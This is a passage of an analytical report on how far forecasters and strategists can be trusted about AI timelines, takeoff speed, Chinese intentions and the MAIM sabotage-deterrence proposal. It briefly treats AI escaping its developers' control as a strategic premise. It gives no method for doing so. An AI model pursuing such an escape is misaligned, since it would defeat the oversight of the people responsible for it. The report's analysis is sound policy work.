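Others overshot by more. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, predicted in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year. *2025 in AI predictions* rates this "mostly false". Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* forecast AGI (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) lists three of its main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong one was that open-source models,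 which anyone can download, would fade. Someone who relied on that prediction would have overestimated how long a leading country could keep its advantage, and a lasting advantage is a main premise of the case for racing.

The annual State of AI Report (2026) publicly grades its own predictions. Of 69 so far, 33 came true, 13 partly did and 23 failed. Whether this 48% hit rate is good depends on calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. A forecaster with this record would be well calibrated if they had given every prediction a 50% chance, but badly overconfident if they had given every one 90%.

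These errors went in both directions, so they don't provide a rule for correcting the next forecast. If the aide had concluded from the 2022 tournament that forecasters are too cautious, and had moved every later forecast towards faster progress, she would have made the panel's forecasts on programming more accurate and *AI 2027* less accurate.

### Dates for human-level AI

Forecasts of when AI will match people have shifted by decades before any of them could be checked. In 2020, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, put AGI at about 2070. By early 2026, the median was about 2033. Both figures come from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers directed and checked. By late July 2026, Metaculus's own question list showed October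 2032.

Forecasters should revise their dates in response to news, but a good forecaster shouldn't be able to tell in advance which way her forecast will move. If Metaculus users in 2020 had expected to bring their date forward by decades, they should have done it at once. Their date moved 37 years earlier in about six years, which suggests that news kept surprising them in the same direction. This fits the tournament results. Some of the change may also reflect a change in who was answering.

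The dates depend heavily on the question. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous survey. The median for the full automation of labour was 2116. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel used a demanding definition of AGI. Its experts gave 2050 and its superforecasters 2047, assuming AGI arrives this century. Metaculus's criteria are easier to meet than many definitions, which helps explain its earlier date.

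Some forecasters have revised their timelines in both directions. The AI Futures Project says its timelines got longer during 2025, but in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) Kokotajlo moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Sarma and colleagues argue that the overall shift towards earlier dates is more convincing because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all show it. This agreement would be stronger evidence if the methods were independent, but people who bet on AI timelines presumably read the models and the surveys. Sarma and colleagues also acknowledge that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts against which to check anyone's calibration.

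### The limits of the time horizon

Many recent forecasts rely on METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then tests models on the same tasks. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a person two hours. The horizon doubled roughly every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and later data suggest that its growth has sped up.

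Small differences in the doubling time have large effects. Going from one hour to a 40-hour working week takes a little over five doublings. That is about 37 months if each doubling takes seven months, and about 21 if each takes four.

In 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Mythos at 16 hours or more, and warned in the May update of *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The horizon is the task length at which a model starts failing half the time, so a model that passes nearly every task has a horizon somewhere beyond the hardest tasks in the set. METR can write longer tasks, but to measure their length it needs skilled people to spend days or weeks on each one. Until it does this, forecasters can say that models have improved but not whether the rate of improvement has changed.

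A model also has no single time horizon, because the length of task it can complete depends on the reliability required and, even more, on the type of task. Mythos had a horizon of about three hours at 80% reliability and at least 16 hours at 50%. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, predicts 50% horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026, but only on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. It predicts a 90% horizon closer to hours or days on the same tasks. AI research includes plenty of work that is hard to check, so a horizon of years on easily checked tasks wouldn't show that AI could replace researchers.

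### Would AI research speed itself up?

The case for a fast takeoff is that AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, and this feedback could build up inside a company before outsiders notice much. The case against is that research needs chips and time to run experiments as well as clever researchers, and ideas may get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Sarma and colleagues describe a camp that expects a decade or more between AI that can do all AI research and superintelligence.

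With a fixed supply of chips, progress keeps accelerating if doubling the research effort more than doubles the efficiency of AI software, but slows if it yields less than a doubling, even when AI does all the research. Automating research is therefore not enough for a fast takeoff, and nobody has been able to observe how large the returns are at that level of automation.

Bottlenecks also limit how much faster research gets when AI speeds up coding. If coding takes up 40% of a research project, with experiments and thinking making up the rest, and AI makes the coding 20 times faster, the project still takes 62% as long as before (60% plus a twentieth of 40%). Research speeds up by a factor of only about 1.6. Believers in a fast takeoff reply that a highly capable AI would find ways around the bottleneck, for example by choosing better experiments and so needing fewer of them. The AI Futures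 Project cites preliminary results in which a recent Anthropic model, Opus 5, matched human experts at this kind of judgment, though only on tasks with checkable answers.

The term "slow takeoff" can mislead because people define it differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls it slow if the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. A two-year takeoff could therefore be moderate by Bostrom's definition and slow by Christiano's, and a strategist who hears "slow" might wrongly conclude that there are decades to prepare.

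The AI Futures Project has tried to forecast the start of this process using coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Its simplest model assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially until a company would rather fire its human programmers than give up AI for coding:

months left = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median guesses are an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 at the threshold and a doubling time of five months, which give a wait of 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months from August 2026. But estimates of current uplift differ widely. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in April, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thinks its result is too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. An uplift of 4 and the 3.5-month doubling time that the group derives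 from Anthropic's surveys give a wait of about nine months. An uplift of 1.04 with Kokotajlo's other guesses gives about 44 months.

The doubling time is also shaky. It comes from two Anthropic surveys, seven months apart, in which the reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4. The first figure is a median among 30 heavy users of the company's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean, so some of the rise may come from the change in method. Kokotajlo points out that a steady tendency to exaggerate wouldn't affect the doubling time much. That's true if staff exaggerate the gain by the same proportion each time, but they may exaggerate more when a new model has just impressed them.

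In an earlier trial, METR had experienced programmers do tasks with and without early-2025 AI tools. They took 19% longer with the tools but believed they had been 20% faster. This clearly illustrates Kahneman and Klein's warning about subjective confidence, since the programmers were judging their own everyday work. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026. The gap between belief and measurement is still a reason to prefer timed tasks to surveys.

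METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. This finding is more useful for this question because it concerns the pace of progress and not just of coding. It is evidence that the feedback has begun, but it doesn't show that the feedback will keep growing. Sarma and colleagues note that companies may need more and more automation just to maintain their current pace.

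Kokotajlo takes some comfort in getting similar dates for automated coding from coding uplift, time horizons and company revenue. But he chose the numbers for all three, and the group admits that its members may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. For the step from automated coding to superintelligence, his median in February was about one year and Lifland's was about two, though the group didn't make clear until August that its forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Their colleague Brendan Halstead adjusts the model by hand. In a quarter of its simulations, he sets a six-month minimum for the next stage of takeoff, in case research has bottlenecks that the model leaves out. That is sensible, but he has no past takeoffs from which to judge whether the share should be a quarter or three-quarters.

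Forecasters can get some feedback by saying in advance what they would conclude from particular results. For METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how fast progress would become in several hypothetical situations. If one of those situations comes about, someone can check the answers. Eighteen people is a small sample, but the method could reveal errors before the takeoff is over.

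### Does it help to know machine learning?

In the 2022 tournament, the specialists assigned about two and a half times as much probability to the actual AI outcomes as the superforecasters did. This may be because they understood the technology, but all four outcomes were on the high side, so forecasters who were simply more optimistic about AI progress would also have scored well, and would have scored worse if progress had stalled.

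Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and specialists in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, so skill or effort mattered. Individually, neither kind of forecaster beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it didn't clearly beat the trend either. So for a question like next year's test scores, the aide should start with the trend and ask the machine-learning researcher why it might not continue. A researcher may know, for example, that the test questions have leaked into the training data.

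The later surveys don't show a consistent advantage for AI experts either. When experts and superforecasters on the institute's panel disagreed in 2025, the experts usually predicted more progress. But by spring 2026, the superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks in 2028, two years before the experts did. Among the people who made predictions for 2025, those who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later.

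The tournament's organisers found correlations close to zero between accuracy on short-term questions and beliefs about catastrophe by 2100. The best short-term forecasters include both worried and unworried people, so the aide can't settle the argument about takeoff by finding out who was best at predicting test scores.

### Testimony from inside the laboratories

According to Sarma and colleagues, most of what outsiders know about AI's contribution to AI research comes from researchers at the leading companies, who have incentives to emphasise it, and the internal records that could confirm it are private.

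The companies' predictions deserve less trust than their observations. In March 2025 Anthropic predicted that "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a researcher tried to define this precisely enough to test and gave it about a 6% chance, though he credited Anthropic for making a prediction at all. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of its panel's forecasts fall far short of laboratory leaders' claims about imminent superintelligence. That gap alone is weak evidence against the leaders, because the same panel underestimated progress on programming.

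The companies also back their predictions with money. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were spending more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure in 2025, which suggests that they believe what they predict. But a company may also build datacentres because it fears being left behind if a rival's forecast is right, and then its spending is not a separate forecast. An engineer's report that a model finished a week's work overnight is easier to use as evidence, because an evaluator with access to the company's records can look up what the model did and how much of it a person had to fix.

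## How reliable are strategists on theirs?

The aide also has to judge how Beijing would use an American delay and whether it would keep an agreement. These are questions for strategists, who seldom get the quick, repeated feedback people need to develop trustworthy intuition, because crises are rare and each one involves different leaders and weapons. Researchers have still scored many thousands of political judgments, and the results look contradictory. In one study experts barely beat chance, while in another intelligence analysts gave 94% of events a probability on the correct side of 50%.

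### Experts against chance

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years on the best-known study, which he published as *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005. About 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists made some 28,000 predictions for it (Gardner and Tetlock, *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, 2011). They divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing ground, holding its position or getting stronger at the next election (Collins, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*). Giving each outcome an equal share of the points would have worked almost as well as the average expert's predictions. A rule that always predicted more of the same did slightly better than the average expert, and formal statistical models did far better.

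Specialists did no better in their own fields than outside them, and years of experience made no difference. Gardner and Tetlock think extra knowledge stops improving forecasts surprisingly early, at about the level of someone who reads *The Economist* attentively. If that holds for China, a professor of Chinese politics may be little better than a well-read aide at predicting what Beijing will do. But Tetlock also tested Berkeley undergraduates, who did much worse than the experts, so some knowledge clearly helps. Collins cites a defence of the experts by the economist Bryan Caplan, who points out that the study left out easy questions, such as whether an economy would grow by a million per cent, which an expert would get right and a random guesser often wouldn't. That explains why random guessing did so well, but not why simple extrapolation beat the experts.

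How the experts thought mattered more than their credentials. Tetlock used "hedgehogs" for those who explained most events with one big idea and "foxes" for those who drew on many ideas and doubted all of them. The foxes forecast better, and when events surprised them, they revised their beliefs by about 59% of the amount probability theory required, compared with 19% for the hedgehogs. The aide could therefore ask a China specialist when he last changed his mind about Beijing, and why.

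### The forecasting tournaments

From 2010 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, paid several teams to compete at forecasting world events. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers, trained them in probability and put many of them in groups. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the team beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second.

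*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events from the first two years of the tournament. The same people tended to do well over time, which luck wouldn't explain. Political knowledge helped predict accuracy, as did cognitive ability and open-mindedness. The result for knowledge can be reconciled with the earlier study. The volunteers were above average in political knowledge, but few would have known as much as Tetlock's experts, so most of them could still gain by knowing more.

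The intelligence agencies also ran a prediction market on their classified network, where about 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts between 2010 and 2020. The Good Judgment Project's best statistical method for pooling forecasts beat this market by roughly 30%. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities and Yagudin, 2022) identifies that result as the source of the common claim that amateur "superforecasters" beat the analysts by 30% without access to secrets. When the project's volunteers traded in a market of their own, they did about as well as the analysts, and the average volunteer did notably worse. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, acknowledges that it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst.

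Even the analysts' results in the comparison may not measure expertise. As one commenter on the review pointed out, a specialist in the Horn of Africa could have spent his time on the market making forecasts about the price of the rouble. The tournaments are therefore good evidence that it helps to train people and pool their forecasts cleverly, but they give the aide little reason to replace her China specialist with a gifted amateur.

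It is also unclear whether the market was more accurate than the agencies' written reports. Researchers took 99 forecasts from reports and asked experienced analysts to read each report and turn its wording into a probability. The market was more accurate than these probabilities. But Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, objects that the analysts' own forecasts were as accurate as the market's, and that their interpretations of the reports closely followed their own opinions. An analyst who thought a coup unlikely may have read the report as giving it a low probability too.

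The agencies made little use of the market. One official estimated that it featured in only 10 to 20 finished reports over its lifetime. For *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) interviewed 25 national security professionals to find out why. Sixty per cent blamed bureaucratic politics, and 56% said that analysts and decision-makers weren't much interested in numerical probabilities, without which analysts will rarely find out how accurate their judgments are.

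### Canadian analysts and NATO officials

One Canadian intelligence unit did attach numbers to its forecasts, in internal versions of its reports. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 of these forecasts, which 15 analysts of the Middle East and Africa had made over about six years. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't:

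Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The Canadian analysts scored 0.074, on a scale where zero is perfect and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at telling what would happen from what wouldn't, so experience seems to have helped in this unit. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes improved the forecasts by making them more extreme, for example by changing 75% to 90%, and 90% to certainty.

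In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), Friedman reports almost the opposite for 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. The officials were taking advanced courses at four institutions, including the US National War College. They made 63,130 judgments, mostly about present facts, such as how likely it was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

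The officials were so overconfident that 68% of them would have got better Brier scores by answering 50% to everything. Someone who says 90% about statements that are true 57% of the time scores about 0.35, which is worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. The officials averaged 0.280. They did know something, because the statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled the benefit. Two minutes of reading about earlier participants' overconfidence improved the average from 0.291 to 0.274, still worse than 0.25.

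They also leaned towards believing whatever claim they were asked about. Friedman asked half of a group questions such as whether ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and asked the other half the reverse. The two average answers should add up to 100%, but across 280 questions they added up to 110%. The aide can run the same check by asking one specialist how likely Beijing is to break an agreement and another how likely it is to keep it.

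### Why the results differ

The studies tested different people on different tasks:

| Study | Who judged | What they judged | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* | About 280 experts | Political and economic outcomes, often five or more years ahead | Anonymous | Barely better than chance; overconfident |
| Good Judgment Project | Volunteers, many trained and in teams | World events, mostly within a year | Competition with public scoring rules | Best teams about as accurate as the Canadians |
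| Mandel and Barnes | 15 regional analysts | Events in the Middle East and Africa, 96% within a year | Managers reviewed the forecasts | Accurate; underconfident |
| Friedman | 1,894 officials | Mostly present facts, on many subjects | Short survey | Very overconfident |

The Canadians' shorter time horizons probably explain much of the gap between them and Tetlock's experts. In *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) note that 59% of the Canadian forecasts looked less than six months ahead. Most governments survive any given six months, and most borders don't move in that time. In one forecast, the Canadians judged it very unlikely that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months, and forecasts like that are usually right.

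Tetlock and Mellers suspect that many of the questions were easy, because more than half of the forecasts were nearly perfect. Mandel and Barnes (2017) found no support for this explanation in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up covering 3,622 forecasts. The analysts did as well on the key judgments, which reports highlight, as on the rest. This is some evidence against Tetlock and Mellers's explanation, but important questions can also be easy.

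Accountability also matters, because the same person could be too confident in a survey and too cautious in a report that her manager has to approve. A Canadian analyst had to defend a forecast to a manager, often after consulting colleagues, and knew that officials would read the report. Tetlock's experts had no such pressure, and Friedman's officials were giving quick answers to a survey. Friedman says his results measure officials' intuitions, which are only one part of a government's decision.

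Correcting all strategists' judgments by the same rule would therefore make some of them less accurate. Friedman advises officials to treat a 90% judgment as nearer to 60%, which is sensible for a confident remark at a conference but would have made the Canadian forecasts worse, because they were already too cautious. The aide should give most weight to a reviewed, written forecast for the next few months and much less to anyone's prediction about Chinese policy in 2031.

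She should also notice that Mandel and Barnes couldn't score the unit's conditional forecasts ("if X happens, then Y is likely"), which were about 15% of its judgments, or its explanations of why something had happened, which were about 25%. AI strategies depend heavily on conditional claims, such as those about whether China would attack if it expected to lose its power, and the Canadians' good record doesn't cover them.

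### What a poor record leaves standing

Strategists also know about mechanisms, and a person can understand a mechanism without being able to predict when it will operate. Geologists can't say when an earthquake will strike, but they can tell engineers where buildings need to be strong. Gardner and Tetlock compare the 2011 Christchurch earthquake, which killed 181 people, with the somewhat larger 2010 earthquake in Haiti, which killed hundreds of thousands. Much of the difference in deaths came from how people had constructed their buildings.

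Strategists study the security dilemma, in which a state arms to protect itself, its neighbour can't be sure of the motive and arms too, and both end up less safe. They also study the problem of credible commitment, in which a promise fails because the other side can see that the promiser will later gain by breaking it. The aide can use these ideas to decide what to look for in a treaty, such as whether a government that stopped complying would gain much before anyone noticed.

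Strategists have theories that predict opposite outcomes from the same action. Deterrence theory implies that building up strength can prevent an attack, and the security dilemma implies that it can provoke one. A strategist who knows both can explain either outcome afterwards. The aide learns more by asking the strategist beforehand which effect he expects to dominate and what he would expect to see if he were wrong.

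Game theory makes this choice explicit. Suppose two governments can each race or hold back. Both get 3 points if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a government that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0. In this game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, racing earns more points whatever the rival does, so both race and get 1 instead of 3. But suppose a lone racer might well lose control of its AI, so racing alone is worth only 2. Holding back is now the best reply to a rival that holds back, and two governments that trust each other to do so can both get 3.

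RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* begins with a Prisoner's Dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but in equilibrium each country sabotages the other, and adding "wonder weapons" or pre-emptive strikes increases the instability. Even if the mathematics is flawless, whether the two countries are in this game or a more hopeful one depends partly on how likely an AI is to escape control, and a strategist has to get that probability from someone else.

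A poor forecasting score does little to undermine a strategist's knowledge of the historical record. A historian who has read the archives can say what leaders considered and feared, whether or not she can predict the next crisis. The lessons people draw from that record are less reliable. *What Do We Really Know* (2025) points out that historians usually know how their story turned out, whereas people judging events in real time don't. Someone reading about a crisis that ended peacefully can easily think that the outcome was predictable from the start. Many of Tetlock's experts similarly misremembered their own forecasts, believing they had given higher odds than they really had to events that later happened.

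Strategists are most reliable on how a particular government works, provided their knowledge is recent. A former official can say which ministry would have to approve an inspection and who would draft the reply to an American proposal, and other officials can often confirm the answers. Intentions are harder to judge. Friedman classes whether Chinese leaders want to overturn the existing order as a question of present fact, and most of the officials he studied were very overconfident on such questions.

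### Escalation without any data

No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, so nobody can check a forecast of one against past cases. The long peace is only weak evidence that the risk is low. About 77 years have passed since the Soviet Union first tested a nuclear weapon. If the annual risk of nuclear war had been 0.1%, the chance of getting through all those years without one would have been about 93%, compared with about 46% if the annual risk had been 1%. The peace is therefore only about twice as likely under the lower risk, even though the risks differ tenfold. Assuming a constant annual risk is also a simplification, because the danger is concentrated in crises.

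Strategists do have evidence about the earlier stages of escalation. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought in Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. These cases show that nuclear powers can kill each other's soldiers and then stop. But both conflicts were over territory, and none of the four governments believed it was about to lose everything to a rival's technology.

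Near misses supply more cases, but people interpret them selectively. Tetlock and Mellers imagine a forecaster who expects a fatal clash between Chinese and Japanese forces in the East China Sea by a certain date. No clash happens, but a junior officer could have started one, so the forecaster may have understood the danger better than those who scored well. But Collins notes that Tetlock's experts often excused their own failed predictions as near misses and hardly ever accepted that excuse from others.

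Ordinary scoring also works badly on this subject. Someone who puts the chance of nuclear war at zero every year will have an almost perfect record until the year it happens. Tetlock and Mellers remark that analysts whose only mistake was missing World War III shouldn't expect public acclaim. A good record on elections and ceasefires is therefore little reason to trust someone who says China would never risk attacking an American datacentre. That person needs to explain what would hold Beijing back and what would happen if that restraint failed.

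### Wargames and tabletop exercises

Strategists use wargames partly to make up for the missing cases. In a wargame, people play governments and respond to events and one another's moves. A tabletop exercise is a simpler version in which participants talk through a scenario and decide what they would do. If the scenario is a theft of American model weights (the files that hold a trained AI system), the players may discover that nobody has the authority to shut the datacentre down, or that two departments each expect the other to call Beijing.

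A wargame can expose a gap in a plan, or show that reasonable people might take an option that the planners had ruled out. It can't show how likely a war is. If six games out of ten end in war, that doesn't make the chance of war 60%, because the players aren't the leaders, nobody dies if they misjudge, and the organisers chose a scenario in which something interesting would happen.

AI exercises have a further weakness, since the organisers must also decide what the AI can do. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. Such games can suggest how a president might react on learning that a rival is two months from superintelligence, but they are not evidence that a rival will ever be that close. Games designed by the same people will also tend to share the same assumptions about takeoff. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, is open about making a similar choice in a report on AGI and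 Chinese and American power. The report stipulates that AGI exists or is about to, and then applies "informed speculation". That is a reasonable way to prepare for such a world, as long as readers don't mistake it for a forecast.

Vivid scenarios can also distort the judgment of people who were thinking clearly before. When Tetlock asked some of his experts whether Canada would break up, their probabilities added up to 100%. He then had them assign a probability to each of many routes to each outcome, through elections, referendums and recessions. The total rose to an average of 158%, and to 209% among the foxes, because every route seemed plausible once they had pictured it. Even after the experts adjusted their numbers to add up to 100%, the foxes were no more accurate than the hedgehogs. Players in an AI wargame could easily make the same error, so organisers should have them write down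 their probabilities beforehand and justify any change by something they learned, such as a missing legal power.

Organisers can learn more by repeating a game with one detail changed. They might tell half the groups that a cyberattack on a datacentre came from China, and the other half that its origin is unknown. If one half retaliated much more often, that would show that attribution matters to players of that kind, though not how much it matters to Xi.

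### Is Beijing racing to superintelligence?

Claims that "China is racing" conflate three possibilities. The Chinese government might want to lead the world in AI, Chinese companies might be trying to build superintelligence, or the government might be directing the nation's resources towards reaching superintelligence before the United States. Many American strategies assume the third kind of race.

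China specialists usually start with policy documents. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" guidelines of August 2025 focused on spreading AI through industry, science and public services, with a target of more than 90% uptake of newer AI devices and agents by 2030. A literal reader will conclude that Beijing sees AI mainly as a way to strengthen the economy. A more suspicious reader will reply that public guidelines wouldn't mention a secret superintelligence project, and that a country with many AI engineers and datacentres could start one quickly.

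In 2024 the Chinese government set up a chip investment fund of 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, but this spending doesn't show whether China is racing. China would need its own chips for a race, but also for factories and weapons, or because Washington had stopped selling it the best ones.

Officials' statements are weak evidence against a race. They include the delegation's dismissal of runaway AI in 2024 and Xi's words about human control after Shenzhen. Company leaders can sound quite different. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described superintelligence as the ultimate goal. An analyst who treats large Chinese companies as arms of the state will give his speech more weight than one who thinks they mostly compete with each other for customers.

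In 2002 American intelligence analysts misjudged why Saddam Hussein was importing aluminium tubes. They concluded that he wanted them for centrifuges to enrich uranium, but he wanted them for conventional rockets. Friedman suggests that focusing on whether Iraq was building nuclear weapons may have made this error more likely, and he recommends weighing several explanations at once. He also cites Nicholas Miller's analysis of 199 American intelligence judgments on nuclear proliferation, which found that they were quite overconfident at first but improved over time. Those judgments are probably the closest precedent for judging a rival's AI programme, so the improvement is encouraging.

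China may be racing to build superintelligence, trying to spread AI through its economy, or staying close enough to the leader to catch up if superintelligence turns out to be real. New datacentres would fit all three explanations. The most useful evidence would be something a government would probably do if it were racing and probably wouldn't do otherwise, such as pooling its companies' chips and researchers under one authority. The graders of *AI 2027* had seen no sign of such pooling by August.

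Suppose the aide began with a 30% chance that Beijing was racing, and thought that a racing government would visibly have pooled its companies by then with 60% probability, and any other government with 10%. Seeing no such move should lower her figure:

0.3 × 0.4 ÷ (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.16

Her estimate falls to about 16%. Specialists could dispute every input, and someone who expects Beijing to hide the effort would replace the 60% with a much lower figure and so barely change their estimate. But they would then be arguing about the specific question of how well China could conceal a national project.

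In late 2026, the public evidence suggested that the Chinese government wanted a powerful and self-sufficient AI industry but had not organised a race to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues had reached roughly the same conclusion. Beijing's approach could change quickly if another model alarmed it as Mythos had. The aide's original question also remains open, because even without such a race, Chinese companies could overtake American ones during a long enough pause just by carrying on as they were.

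### Will allies go along?

Many AI strategies also assume that American allies will help keep advanced chips from China, and events have partly tested this assumption. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them, but Dutch and Japanese companies also sold essential machines. A strategist could have predicted that the Dutch and Japanese governments would refuse to join the restrictions because the sales were valuable, or would agree because they rely on American protection and many of the machines contain American parts.

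They agreed, and Japan's controls took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch ones that September. But Chinese companies bought a lot of equipment before the rules tightened, and the allies kept arguing with Washington about whether their firms could service machines they had already sold. The predictions "allies will comply" and "allies will drag their feet" were therefore both partly right, and a forecaster could have learned from the outcome only by naming the machines and the date in advance. Whether China bought enough equipment in the meantime to narrow the American lead is a question for experts in chipmaking.

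## What did strategists and technologists dispute in the plan to deter superintelligence by sabotage?

Forecasters and strategists usually work on separate questions, but MAIM had them arguing about the same one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang published it in March 2025. Three RAND researchers criticised it that month and others followed. In September Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, his colleague at the Center for AI Safety, answered several critics at once. The original argument, in *Superintelligence Strategy*, runs roughly:

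1. A state with sole control of superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and so dominate its rivals.
2. The likeliest route there is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research that produces better AI systems.
3. A recursion endangers rivals whether or not the state keeps control of it, and they can't rely on its promises.
4. Its rivals are able to sabotage the project.
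5. So they will threaten to, and a state that expects this won't make an open bid for dominance.
6. States should make this standoff safer by discussing red lines (the actions that would provoke an attack), allowing inspections and leaving their AI projects open to sabotage.

The second step is a premise about capability, the third and fifth are about strategy, and the first and fourth mix the two. The sixth is a recommendation, and some of the later confusion arose because critics and defenders did not separate it from the other steps.

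### Would the threat make anyone stop?

The RAND critics were Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They argued that a state which halts its AI programme loses the programme, and that a state which suffers sabotage loses much the same thing, so it might as well carry on and hope. This is an argument about incentives, and a little arithmetic makes it easier to judge. Suppose a government values winning at 100 points and giving up at 0. Sabotage would stop it with probability *p*, and being stopped by force would cost it a further *D* points in wrecked equipment or wider conflict. Carrying on is then worth

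(1 − *p*) × 100 − *p* × *D*

If *D* is zero, carrying on beats giving up unless sabotage is certain to work. If sabotage works 80% of the time, the threat deters only when *D* is above 25, and if it works half the time, *D* has to be above 100. A government that expects its rival to keep going would also value giving up at less than zero, so it would be even harder to deter. Rehman and colleagues are therefore right that losing the programme isn't much of a threat by itself. Deterrence has to come mostly from the extra damage, which turns sabotage into war.

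Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that won't stop. Such a state would have to spend money on protecting its project instead of on research. If it also refused to negotiate as the attacks got worse, its rivals would know what kind of state they were dealing with. This is plausible, but it changes the claim from MAIM preventing a race to MAIM slowing one down. They add that they don't believe any state would really press on against such a response. That is a prediction about how governments behave under extreme pressure, which neither of them specializes in. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, and Khoja studied mathematics and computer science and does technical and policy research. The RAND researchers have the relevant training, though no government has ever faced this choice.

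Rehman and colleagues also called the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a bid for total dominance is the coercive act and sabotage is self-defence. They expect opinion to shift towards this view as officials grasp what superintelligence could do, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Whether the sabotage would be justified is a value judgment, but the threat's effects depend on how the victim sees it. If China disabled an American datacentre today, most Americans would surely call it an attack rather than self-defence.

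The two sides also disagree about whether sabotage would work. Mazarr says neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja say that frontier projects need datacentres too large and hot to bury easily, that most laboratories have remarkably lax security, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They may be answering different questions, since stopping one project doesn't require destroying a whole industry. Whether sabotage would work depends on how many sites could take over an interrupted training run, and how many of those China could reach.

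### Would anyone see it coming?

To stop a recursion, a state has to know that one is under way. Rehman and colleagues worried that bad intelligence could trigger an attack too early. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold developed the point in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Chips, computing power and datacentres are the easiest things to watch, but better algorithms can matter as much and are harder to see. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, built for much less money than comparable American models, senior officials in Washington said they were surprised. Arnold adds that progress may come in sudden spurts and that at least a dozen American laboratories are building frontier models. Spying could also cause trouble, because an agent checking a rival's progress looks much like one stealing its secrets.

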